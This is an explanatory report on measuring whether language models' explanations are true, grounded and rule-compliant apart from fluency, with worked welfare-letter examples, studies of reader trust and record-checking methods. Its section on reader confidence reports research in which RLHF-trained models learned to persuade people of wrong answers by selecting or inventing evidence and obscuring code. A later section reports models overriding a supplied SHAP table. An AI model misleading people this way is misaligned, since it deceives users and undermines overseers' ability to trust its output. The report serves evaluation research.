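# Measuring whether language models' explanations are true and supported, apart from how well they read

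## What are the separate qualities of an explanation?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developers first fit it to a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to give answers that people find helpful and accurate. People use these models to answer questions and to explain things, such as why a doctor reached a diagnosis, why a website recommended a film, or why a welfare office turned down a claim. Here, an explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for a fact, a decision or a prediction. It can be true or false, well or badly supported, right or wrong about the rules, and easy or hard to use, but it nearly always reads well.

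Models can be fluent and wrong because of how they are trained. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model that has learned them also gets new sentences right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can complete "was born on" with a well-formed date even if the training text never gave the date. Their mathematical argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, it also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. Later training reduces these errors, but most of the popular tests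 that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards a confident guess. When they asked three well-known chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, they got three different answers, all fluent but wrong.

### What each quality is compared with

Researchers have used many different names for the qualities they rate in machine-written text. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues complain in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* that this makes results hard to compare across papers. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) offers a way to sort these names, using a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. For each quality, they must state whether it concerns the text's form or its content, and whether a judge needs anything beyond the text, such as the system's input or an outside body of knowledge.

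Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, whatever its content, and a judge needs only to know the language to rate it. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020; NLG stands for natural language generation) defines it as correct grammar, word choice and spelling. Shimorina and Belz point out that a sentence can be grammatical and still be wrong or nonsensical. Some working definitions are looser. The more detailed wordings compared in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) also require fluent sentences to have "clear meanings", so a judge who follows them is scoring something besides fluency.

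Factual correctness means that the explanation's claims are true. Where possible, a checker compares the explanation with a record of the particular case, such as a case file, a patient's chart, or a log of actions. Records sometimes contain mistakes, so a match is strong evidence that the explanation is true, but not proof.

A claim is grounded if it is supported by its source, meaning the document the model cited or received. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to this source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. One of their sources gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to work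 out his age from the two dates.

An explanation has authoritative support when it is grounded in a source that is valid, current and applicable to the case. It has rule compliance when it applies the governing rule correctly and includes everything the rules require. Anyone judging rule compliance therefore needs both the rule and the facts of the case.

Clarity depends on the reader. The Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard* quotes the international standard, which counts a communication as plain if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find, and use it. The last condition is the most demanding, because readers can feel they have understood a text without being able to use it. What they can do after reading is better evidence than that feeling. It also matters who the intended readers are, since a paragraph that is clear to a benefits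 officer may be useless to the person who applied.

### One letter and its variations

An invented case shows how these qualities come apart. A welfare office has a file that gives an applicant's monthly income as 1,450 pounds and records a disability. The official guidance sets an income limit of 1,400 pounds, which applies after the office has deducted 100 pounds for a disabled applicant. A language model drafts the decision letter:

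> We have refused your application because your monthly income of £1,450 is above the £1,400 limit. You can find the limit in the official guidance on income.

The refusal is wrong, because 1,450 less 100 is 1,350, which is 50 pounds under the limit. The income in the letter matches the file, and the limit appears in the guidance where the letter cites it. The English is faultless, and the applicant will understand it at once. The mistake is in the step from the figures to the conclusion, so checking each figure separately won't reveal it.

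It is also a plausible mistake for a model to make. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) note that when a special condition conflicts with a broader rule, the model may have been trained on far more text about the broader rule, and may follow that text rather than the document it has just received.

Now suppose the model gets it right. Suppose too that income is the only test, and that the rules oblige the office to give a deadline for appeals in every letter:

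> Your monthly income is £1,450. We deduct £100 because you are disabled, which leaves £1,350. This is below the limit of £1,400 in the current guidance on income, so you qualify. If you disagree with this decision, you can appeal within one month.

Small changes to this letter spoil one quality after another.

| Quality | Compared with | A change that spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | The applicant's file | The letter gives the income as £1,430 and the remainder as £1,330, still under the limit |
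| Groundedness | The cited source | The citation leads to a chapter on housing that contains nothing about income |
| Authoritative support | The source that governs this case | The citation leads to last year's guidance, since withdrawn, which had the same limit and deduction |
| Rule compliance | The governing rules | The model leaves out the deadline for appeals |
| Clarity | The applicant | "Assessable income of £1,450, net of the £100 disregard, does not exceed the prescribed threshold of £1,400; entitlement subsists" |
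| Fluency | The English language | "You income are £1,450 the month. We takes off £100 for disabled, it leave £1,350" |

The letter with the wrong income still reaches the right decision, so anyone who checks only outcomes will pass it. The letter that cites withdrawn guidance is harder to catch, because its figures are all correct and appear on the cited page. It becomes a problem when the limit changes and the model keeps citing the old page. Most applicants could act on the letter in broken English, but fewer could act on one that says "entitlement subsists".

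The qualities are separate but not wholly independent. Authoritative support includes groundedness by definition, so a citation to the housing chapter lacks both, whereas a citation to the withdrawn guidance lacks only authority. Enough bad grammar will make an explanation less clear. If the model had overstated the income by 100 pounds instead of understating it by 20, the remainder would have come to 1,450 pounds, and the error would have changed the decision as well as the figure.

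### Truth and support

A claim can be grounded and still false, because its source can be wrong. If a misprint in the guidance changed the limit from 1,400 to 1,440 pounds, a letter that gave the limit as 1,440 and cited the page would pass any test of groundedness. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports a real example from checking machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers, had written that the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence on Wikipedia supported this, but a table there listed only one award, and the news article used as the sentence's source did not support the claim.

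A claim can also be true but unsupported. Magesh and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers that the United States Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call this answer misgrounded, and they call the same answer with no citation ungrounded. Only the misgrounded answer tells the reader something false about a source. Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on which page the checker reads. An annotator for Min and colleagues marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported. Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention it, but the page about *Românul* does.

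Rashkin and colleagues' test makes no absolute judgement about whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

Researchers use terms in this area inconsistently, and some need to be defined before scores can mean much. Computer scientists mostly use "groundedness" for support by the documents a system received, whether or not those documents are right. Magesh and colleagues use it in a stricter legal sense, for support by law that actually governs the question. This report uses "groundedness" in the first sense and calls the second "authoritative support". "Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis on fact-checking, uses it for agreement with the supplied evidence. Here it means whether an explanation of a decision reflects what actually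 produced that decision, which is close to how Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) use it in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*. "Hallucination" is best avoided in scoring because a count of hallucinations may be a count of either of two things. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word once meant output without a basis in the input, but now also covers anything factually wrong.

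### Claims, entailment, precision and recall

Evaluators rarely give one verdict on a whole text, because most texts are partly right. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Min and colleagues therefore break a text into short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They call these atomic facts, but "atomic claims" is a safer name because some of them are false. In one of their illustrations, two texts score 66.7% and 10% when judges calculate the share of claims that are supported, while both score zero under an all-or-nothing standard.

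The refusal letter contains several such claims: the applicant's monthly income is 1,450 pounds, the limit is 1,400 pounds, and the limit appears in the official guidance. Each claim has to make sense by itself, which sometimes requires rewriting it. Rashkin and colleagues observe that nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to.

Evaluators commonly judge whether a source supports a claim by asking whether the source entails it, meaning that if the source is true, the claim must be true as well. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) has human labellers choose entailment if the claim is definitely true given the source, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the source does not settle the matter. The guidance in the invented case entails that a disabled applicant with 1,450 pounds a month is within the limit, contradicts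 the claim that the applicant is over it, and is neutral on whether the limit will rise in April. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, the guidance entails that there is an income limit, but a reader could not infer the guidance from the fact that a limit exists.

Evaluators can choose how strict to make the test. An older definition, quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), is met if a person reading the source would typically infer that the claim is "most likely true". The reader may use common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is also a citizen of it. A checker using this definition will pass some claims that would fail if the source had to show they were definitely true.

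The wording of the claim matters at least as much. The guidance entails the claim "the limit is 1,400 pounds" but contradicts the claim "this disabled applicant, with 1,450 pounds a month, is over the limit". Both are fair readings of the same refusal letter. The disability appears only in the applicant's file, so an evaluator who doesn't read the file alongside the guidance will find only the entailment.

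Once each claim has a label, precision is a simple fraction:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims made

Min and colleagues' FActScore averages this fraction over a model's responses, leaving out prompts the model declined to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the measure's three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are tolerable for biographies. Equal weight is hard to defend in a decision letter, because the date the office received the form would count as much as the reason for the refusal.

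A text can also have high precision and still mislead as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, but a reader cannot tell from it which facts are about which person.

Precision has a further weakness, which Min and colleagues acknowledge: a model can raise it by writing less. Recall is the counterweight:

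recall = required points made ÷ all required points

Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing what the text should have contained. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead sets a target number, K, of supported claims that a good answer should reach. In its worked example, six of a response's 14 claims are supported, so precision is 0.43. With K set at 7, recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and F1, which combines the two (twice their product divided by their sum), is 0.57. A target number is convenient, but any seven supported claims will meet it, even if the reader has no use for them.

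Measuring the recall of an explanation requires a list of the facts it should include. For the applicant in the invented case, the list would have five entries: the income, the disability, the deduction, the 1,350 pounds that remain, and the limit. The refusal letter gets the income, the limit and the location of the limit right, so its precision on those three claims is 100%. Only the income and the limit are on the list, so its recall is two out of five. Recall reveals the omission here only because whoever drew up the list already knew the rule. It also does not test the conclusion, since the model could add the three missing facts, raise recall to 100%, and still end the letter with a refusal.

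## Do readers mistake a well-written explanation for a true one?

The refusal letter in the invented case is wrong, but its prose gives the applicant no reason to doubt it. Experiments suggest that people who cannot check an explanation often trust it more because of features unrelated to its truth, such as its length, its polish or a mention of brain scans. Most of these effects are modest, and one of the best known recently failed to replicate. People who know the subject are harder to sway, though their knowledge helps less than one might expect.

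### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person takes in information. Smooth prose can produce it, and so can clear print or having seen the statement before. Print and repetition are convenient to study because experimenters can vary them without changing the wording.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much judgements ordinarily vary).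 Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

Ease of reading may affect truth judgments less than earlier studies suggested. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

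The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had encountered before as truer, by about 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. Ye and colleagues still call this a small effect, and it varied widely between studies.

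None of these experiments varied the quality of the writing. They make it plausible that readers find a claim more credible when it is well written, but they cannot measure how much more.

### Detail that explains nothing

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to people and asked how satisfying they found an explanation of each. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to either explanation.

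*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) recounts an experiment in which adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience. On average, all three groups still preferred the good explanations to the bad ones.

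Väth and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a gap they found surprisingly small given that the bad ones explained nothing. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But greater expertise did not make people significantly better at telling good explanations from bad, and some academics with years of experience gave a mere restatement two or three points.

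*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found, in a study of 322 people, that longer explanations were more satisfying, as were explanations with irrelevant neuroscience. The two effects were independent of each other.

However, finding an explanation satisfying is not quite the same as believing it. The bad explanations in these studies were empty rather than false, and participants did not have to judge whether they were true. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to a text had a mild effect overall, and that the effect was stronger on ratings of satisfaction than on judgments of how convincing the text was. Some of the appeal may therefore come from how much people enjoy an explanation, with less effect on what they believe.

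### Confidence in a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked readers directly how much they believed a model's answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, all since surpassed by newer models. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, then had the model explain that answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most did not know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

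The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right, partly because the researchers chose many that the models were unsure about.

Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two ways readers' confidence can be less accurate than the model's own probabilities. There is a calibration gap if readers' confidence matches the answers' actual accuracy less closely than the model's does, and a discrimination gap if readers are worse than the model at telling which answers are right. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right may be well calibrated if 60% are right, but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Both gaps appeared in the experiments. The model's probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers didn't get that information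 from its explanations.

In a further experiment, another 179 people read explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not make the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen each answer before writing the explanation. This is good evidence that a feature of the text can by itself change what readers believe, although length is not fluency. A longer explanation usually contains more details, which readers may reasonably take as evidence.

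Training can make wrong answers more convincing. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, the training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge the correctness of answers from a model before and after RLHF. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24.1% for questions about long passages and 18.3% for programming problems.

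Smooth prose was only part of the cause. A reader wary only of polish would miss that the trained model had also learned to select or invent evidence for its answers, and that some of its programs had become harder to read, which made their faults harder to find.

Similar results come from medicine, where people often have no way to check the answers they get. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 people without medical training rated answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the rest, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow the advice.

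Maes and colleagues call an explanation misleading only if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They cite an online experiment by Danry and colleagues in which inaccurate explanations from a model could persuade people more than accurate ones did. They attribute this to the model's ability to give coherent reasons for wrong information. A writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts can choose whichever reasons fit together best.

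### Four ratings of the same text

In most of these studies, people gave a single overall judgement or rated qualities that are hard to separate. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (explainable AI), Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked for four ratings of each text. They took 20 snippets of conversation from an earlier study, in which people had questioned a computer system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk prediction and the system had replied by filling in fixed templates. They had an OpenAI GPT-4 model write alternative replies, and told it to rely only on the information they supplied. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople compared the two versions in random order, scoring each from 1 to 5.

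| Quality | Experts: template | Experts: model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both experts and laypeople found the model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful, but the experts rated them lower for factual correctness. Laypeople rated them slightly higher for correctness, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The abstract's claim that laypeople rated the model's replies as more accurate is therefore too strong. It is safer to conclude that they did not notice the difference the experts saw.

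The clearest case involved SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input, such as a person's blood sugar, pushed a prediction up or down. The system's designers had flipped the chart's axis to make it easier for laypeople to read. The model's instructions explained this, but the model sometimes interpreted the axis the usual way and got the direction of an effect wrong. Experts rated its SHAP explanations 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Laypeople also rated them lower, at 3.29 compared with 3.91, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Laypeople still preferred the model's explanations overall.

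These results need some caution because only seven of the 20 participants rated every dialogue, and raters hardly agreed about correctness. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, the experts scored 0.018 and the laypeople 0.036. Agreement on coherence was close to 0.5 in both groups. The experts' average is therefore more trustworthy than any one expert's opinion of a particular reply.

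The correctness rating also mixed truth with support. Raters had to say whether the information was "accurate and grounded in the given context and data", and to count any information not found in that context as incorrect, however plausible. A true but unsupported remark would therefore have lost marks, as a false one would. The "usefulness" rating measured only whether raters felt the explanation had helped them.

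Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that the templates were also more technical and less polished than the model's replies. Because polish and content both differed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the preference. A cleaner experiment would present the same claims, some true and some false, in both good and bad prose, and measure how much the quality of the prose changed the ratings of truth.

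### When people can tell the difference

People can judge truth reasonably well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, about three times the size of the repetition effect. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

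News items are easier to judge than most explanations, because readers often know something about the events and some false stories are implausible. But a model's error may be one wrong step among several correct figures, as in the refusal letter, and the reader may have consulted the model because the subject is unfamiliar.

Rating writing quality and truth separately can help knowledgeable readers tell them apart. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KoGEM, a test of 1,524 Korean grammar questions from official exams. Models were asked to choose an answer and explain it briefly, and three native Korean speakers then rated explanations from three of the models. The raters did not assume that a fluent explanation was correct, and they scored all three models lower for faithfulness, which the paper defines as factual accuracy, than for fluency. HyperCLOVA-HCX-003,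 from the Korean company NAVER, scored 0.98 for fluency and 0.80 for faithfulness, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and 0.86, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.00 and 0.92.

It is less certain that the raters caught all the errors. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale like the one above. HyperCLOVA-HCX-003 had answered only 45% of the grammar questions correctly, and the other two models 58% and 60%. The 0.80 therefore looks generous, unless the explanations of wrong answers still made some true remarks about grammar or the raters saw more explanations of right answers than of wrong ones. Native speakers are well placed to say whether a Korean sentence sounds natural, but judging a claim about grammar takes different knowledge, and the people who took the same exam questions got only 63% of them right.

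*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies are useful warnings because readers can notice them without knowing the subject, but a wrong explanation can be consistent. A source helps fully only if it is relevant and the reader opens it.

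An explanation's wording can also warn readers that an answer may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence followed the certainty an explanation expressed. They then matched the wording to the model's own probability, so that the explanation for a low-probability answer began with an expression of doubt. This narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The ordinary explanations had given people little basis for adjusting their trust. The method depends on the model's probabilities being informative, because a wrong answer with a high probability would still come with a confident explanation.

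### Is fluency a reasonable cue?

Trusting what is easy to read can be reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything and a shortcut that is right more often than not is useful. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that ease of processing can be such a shortcut. People correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia far more often than they name any particular wrong city. If true statements generally come up more often than false ones, they will become easier to process, and a person who relies on that ease will tend to believe the true ones. On this account, people learn to associate ease with truth because statements that are easy to process are more often true.

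A similar case exists for prose. A person who writes a clear explanation of a tax rule has probably taken some trouble over it, and may have taken trouble over the rule as well. Whether this makes fluency a good cue depends on how often false explanations are fluent too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds that a fluent explanation is true = odds that any explanation is true × (share of true explanations that are fluent ÷ share of false explanations that are fluent)

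Suppose half of all explanations on some subject are true, and human authors write fluently in 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Fluency is then twice as common among true explanations as among false ones, so the odds that a fluent explanation is true rise from even to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. Now suppose a model writes the explanations. It is also right half the time, but it writes fluently in 99% of cases whether it is right or wrong. Its fluency is therefore no evidence of truth, and the chance stays at 50%. A reader who judges the model's fluent explanations as if people had written them will still put the chance at 67%.

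The experiments suggest that how well a model's text reads is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the KoGEM ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had perfect scores for fluency, so a reader could not have used fluency to tell which was more accurate. HyperCLOVA-HCX-003 scored lowest for both fluency and accuracy, as we would expect if the two were linked, but a gap of 0.02 in fluency is too small for most readers to notice. In Feustel and colleagues' study, the replies that both groups found more coherent were the ones that experts found less correct.

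A more accurate model does not make fluency better evidence of truth. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who trusts all its fluent explanations will usually be right, but only because the model usually is. Fluency does not raise that figure or help the reader find the 5% that are wrong. Higher accuracy may even make it harder for readers to learn that fluency is uninformative, because they will see so few fluent errors.

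Familiarity may still help readers judge whether a claim is true. If a reader has already seen a claim in several independent sources, that is evidence that it is true, however the model phrases it. Models also make fewer errors about widely repeated facts, such as capital cities. But a false claim can also become familiar if many websites publish text from the same few models, because those websites are not independent sources.

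People can learn to stop treating ease of reading as a sign of truth, at least in a laboratory. Unkelbach reported in 2007 that people began to treat it as a sign of falsehood after he trained them on a set of statements in which the easy-to-read ones were mostly false. The training depended on telling people which statements were true. Someone who reads a model's explanation of a benefits decision seldom gets such feedback, and may never learn that the decision was wrong unless somebody rechecks the file.

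## How is an explanation checked against records?

Rechecking a file by hand is slow, so researchers have broken the job into steps that a person or a program can follow, though every step can introduce errors. The checker settles which record to use, splits the explanation into atomic claims, finds the entry relevant to each claim, labels the claim, and counts the labels.

### From a file to a score

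Checking an explanation against records requires deciding which documents count, and as of what date. If an applicant's income rises in April, a March letter with the old income will look wrong against the April file, even though it was right when the office sent it. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem with *VeriFact*, a program that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's electronic record. They removed the doctor's discharge summary from the record and kept only the notes entered before it, because otherwise every statement in the summary would have matched itself.

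The next step is to split the text into claims. Doctors' summaries contain instructions, questions and fragments, which are neither true nor false. In the summaries that Chung and colleagues examined, such problems made 19.8% of sentences impossible to check. After a language model rewrote the summaries as atomic claims, the figure was 0.4%. But rewriting can also produce nonsense. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and several conditions that the tests had ruled out. From this the model extracted the claim that the ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot detect. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models differ widely in how well they extract claims from clinical notes. Gemini's claims were relevant and correct, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. Precision depends on the number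 of claims, so two programs that split the same text differently can give it different scores.

How a checker finds the right entry depends on the format of the record. If the record is a database, the checker can turn the claim into a query. *DOSSIER* introduces a system in which a language model receives the layout of the database, but none of the patient's data, and writes a query whose results a doctor can scan. If the record consists of notes in ordinary prose, the checker has to search them. VeriFact retrieves up to 50 statements from the record that seem relevant to the claim and passes them to an automated judge.

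People can also do the matching by hand, as they did for *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*. When an explanation mentioned a heart rate of 120, the evaluators looked for that figure among the patient's vital signs. When an explanation mentioned homelessness, they checked that someone had documented it and that the model had not inferred it from demographic data.

The label depends on what the checker finds. Suppose the welfare office's model writes: "You applied on 3 March. You live alone, you are disabled, and your monthly income is £1,450."

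| Claim | Entry in the file | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant applied on 3 March | 5 March | Contradicted |
| The applicant lives alone | None | Not found |
| The applicant is disabled | Disability recorded | Supported |
| The applicant's monthly income is £1,450 | £1,450 | Supported |

The file supports two of the four claims, so precision is 50%. Suppose the letter should have given five facts: the date, the disability, the income, the rent and the savings. It gets two of them right, so recall is 40%.

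It is better to report all three shares (50% supported, 25% contradicted and 25% not found) than precision alone, because a precision of 50% does not necessarily mean an error rate of 50%. The file contradicts one of the four claims and has no record of whether the applicant lives alone. If the file is accurate, either one or two of the claims are false, and nobody can tell which without asking the applicant.

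In the hospital summaries, counting "not found" as "false" would make the doctors seem less truthful than the language model, even though they knew more. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had spoken to the patients and could read notes from other wards, which the research database lacks, so many of their statements had no match in the record. The model had only the record to work from, so a larger share of its statements had a match.

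A contradicted claim needs to be corrected, while one that is not found needs a source. If the record was the model's only source, failing to find the claim there is a good reason to suspect that the model made it up, but the search may also have missed the evidence. When Chung and colleagues let VeriFact retrieve more statements for each claim, its labels agreed with the doctors' more often, and agreement was still rising at 50 statements per claim.

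### A table turned into a story

An explanation is easiest to check against a record when the record is a short table of numbers. SHAP, the method behind some of the explanations in Feustel and colleagues' study, produces such a table. For one prediction, such as a student's chance of passing an exam, it gives each feature (each piece of information about the student) a number, which is the feature's average effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other features. Checking an explanation against this table does not test whether the numbers reflect how the prediction program really works.

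Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave language models tables of the four most important features and asked for a story of about ten sentences. The predictions concerned football awards, credit risk and exam results. A second model, GPT-4o, then received each story with a list of the features' names and descriptions. For every feature in the story it extracted the rank (how important the feature was compared with the others), the sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and, if the story gave one, the value (such as two goals). The score for each of these properties is a fraction:

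agreement = features that match the table ÷ features for which the story gives that property

Here is an invented example, in which the program predicts a student's chance of passing.

| Feature | Value | SHAP value | Rank in table | Rank in story | Sign in story | Value in story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 2 | −0.15 | 1 | 1 | − | 2 |
| Absences | 12 | −0.09 | 2 | 3 | − | 12 |
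| Weekly hours of study | 6 | +0.06 | 3 | 2 | + | 6 |
| Weekly hours of paid work | 8 | +0.03 | 4 | 4 | − | Not given |

The story swaps the ranks of absences and study, so two of the four ranks match and rank agreement is 0.50. It presents paid work as a handicap, but the table shows that it helps slightly, so sign agreement is 0.75. All three values it gives are correct, so value agreement is 1.00.

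A swap always makes two ranks wrong, so the 0.50 comes from a single mistake. The 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because a story that gave only one value would score the same if that value were right. Vague wording can also lower the score of a story that contains no false statement. If the story doesn't make clear which of two features mattered more, the extracted rank may not match the table.

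The method depends on accurate extraction, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested in two ways. They generated 60 stories from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and the check flagged all 60. They also wrote 60 stories themselves, and the check flagged eight. Seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, which left one false alarm. These results are encouraging, but a shuffled table usually produces several errors in one story and the check needed to catch only one, so a story with a single wrong sign is a harder test.

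On ordinary tables, all four language models scored at least 0.96 for sign agreement and at least 0.82 for rank agreement. Stories written by the researchers scored about 0.97 for sign and 0.94 to 0.97 for rank, so people make sign and rank errors too.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the tables before giving them to the models, but scored the stories against the original tables. A model that followed the altered table exactly would score zero for both rank and sign. Rank agreement was close to zero, at 0.01 to 0.06. Sign agreement was between 0.15 and 0.31, above the 0.04 or so expected from the models' usual error rate, because the models had often flipped the signs back. In the student data, they did this most with past failures, which the altered table had sometimes listed as helpful.

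These corrections were right only because the tampered table was wrong. In real use nobody has tampered with the table, and a surprising sign may be the most important thing in it. If a prediction program has learned to favour students who have failed before, its users need to know, and a story that swaps the surprising sign for the expected one will hide this from them.

Tampering with the tables barely changed how similar the stories were to human-written ones. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also measured this similarity, by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. On this measure, where 1 means identical, the ordinary stories scored about 0.92 or 0.93. The stories from tampered tables scored at most about 0.01 lower, because they still mentioned the same features in much the same words.

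The stories also contained claims that can't be checked against a SHAP table. The models had to suggest why each feature mattered, for instance that football fans dislike aggressive play. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score these suggestions by perplexity, which measures how improbable a string of words is according to a language model. They rewrote 47 suggestions to make them less reasonable, and perplexity fell in only five cases. But on the stories from tampered tables, perplexity fell for some models, probably because they had produced plausible-sounding reasons for implausible effects, so low perplexity is a better sign of fluency than of truth.

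### Revising stories and comparing groups

Two later studies used the rank, sign and value scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses them to correct stories automatically. One model extracts the ranks, signs and values, a simple program lists the mismatches, and another model revises the story. The paper tests five language models in five arrangements, starting from the same 100 stories each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the simplest arrangement, reducing the number of stories with an error from 30 to 3.

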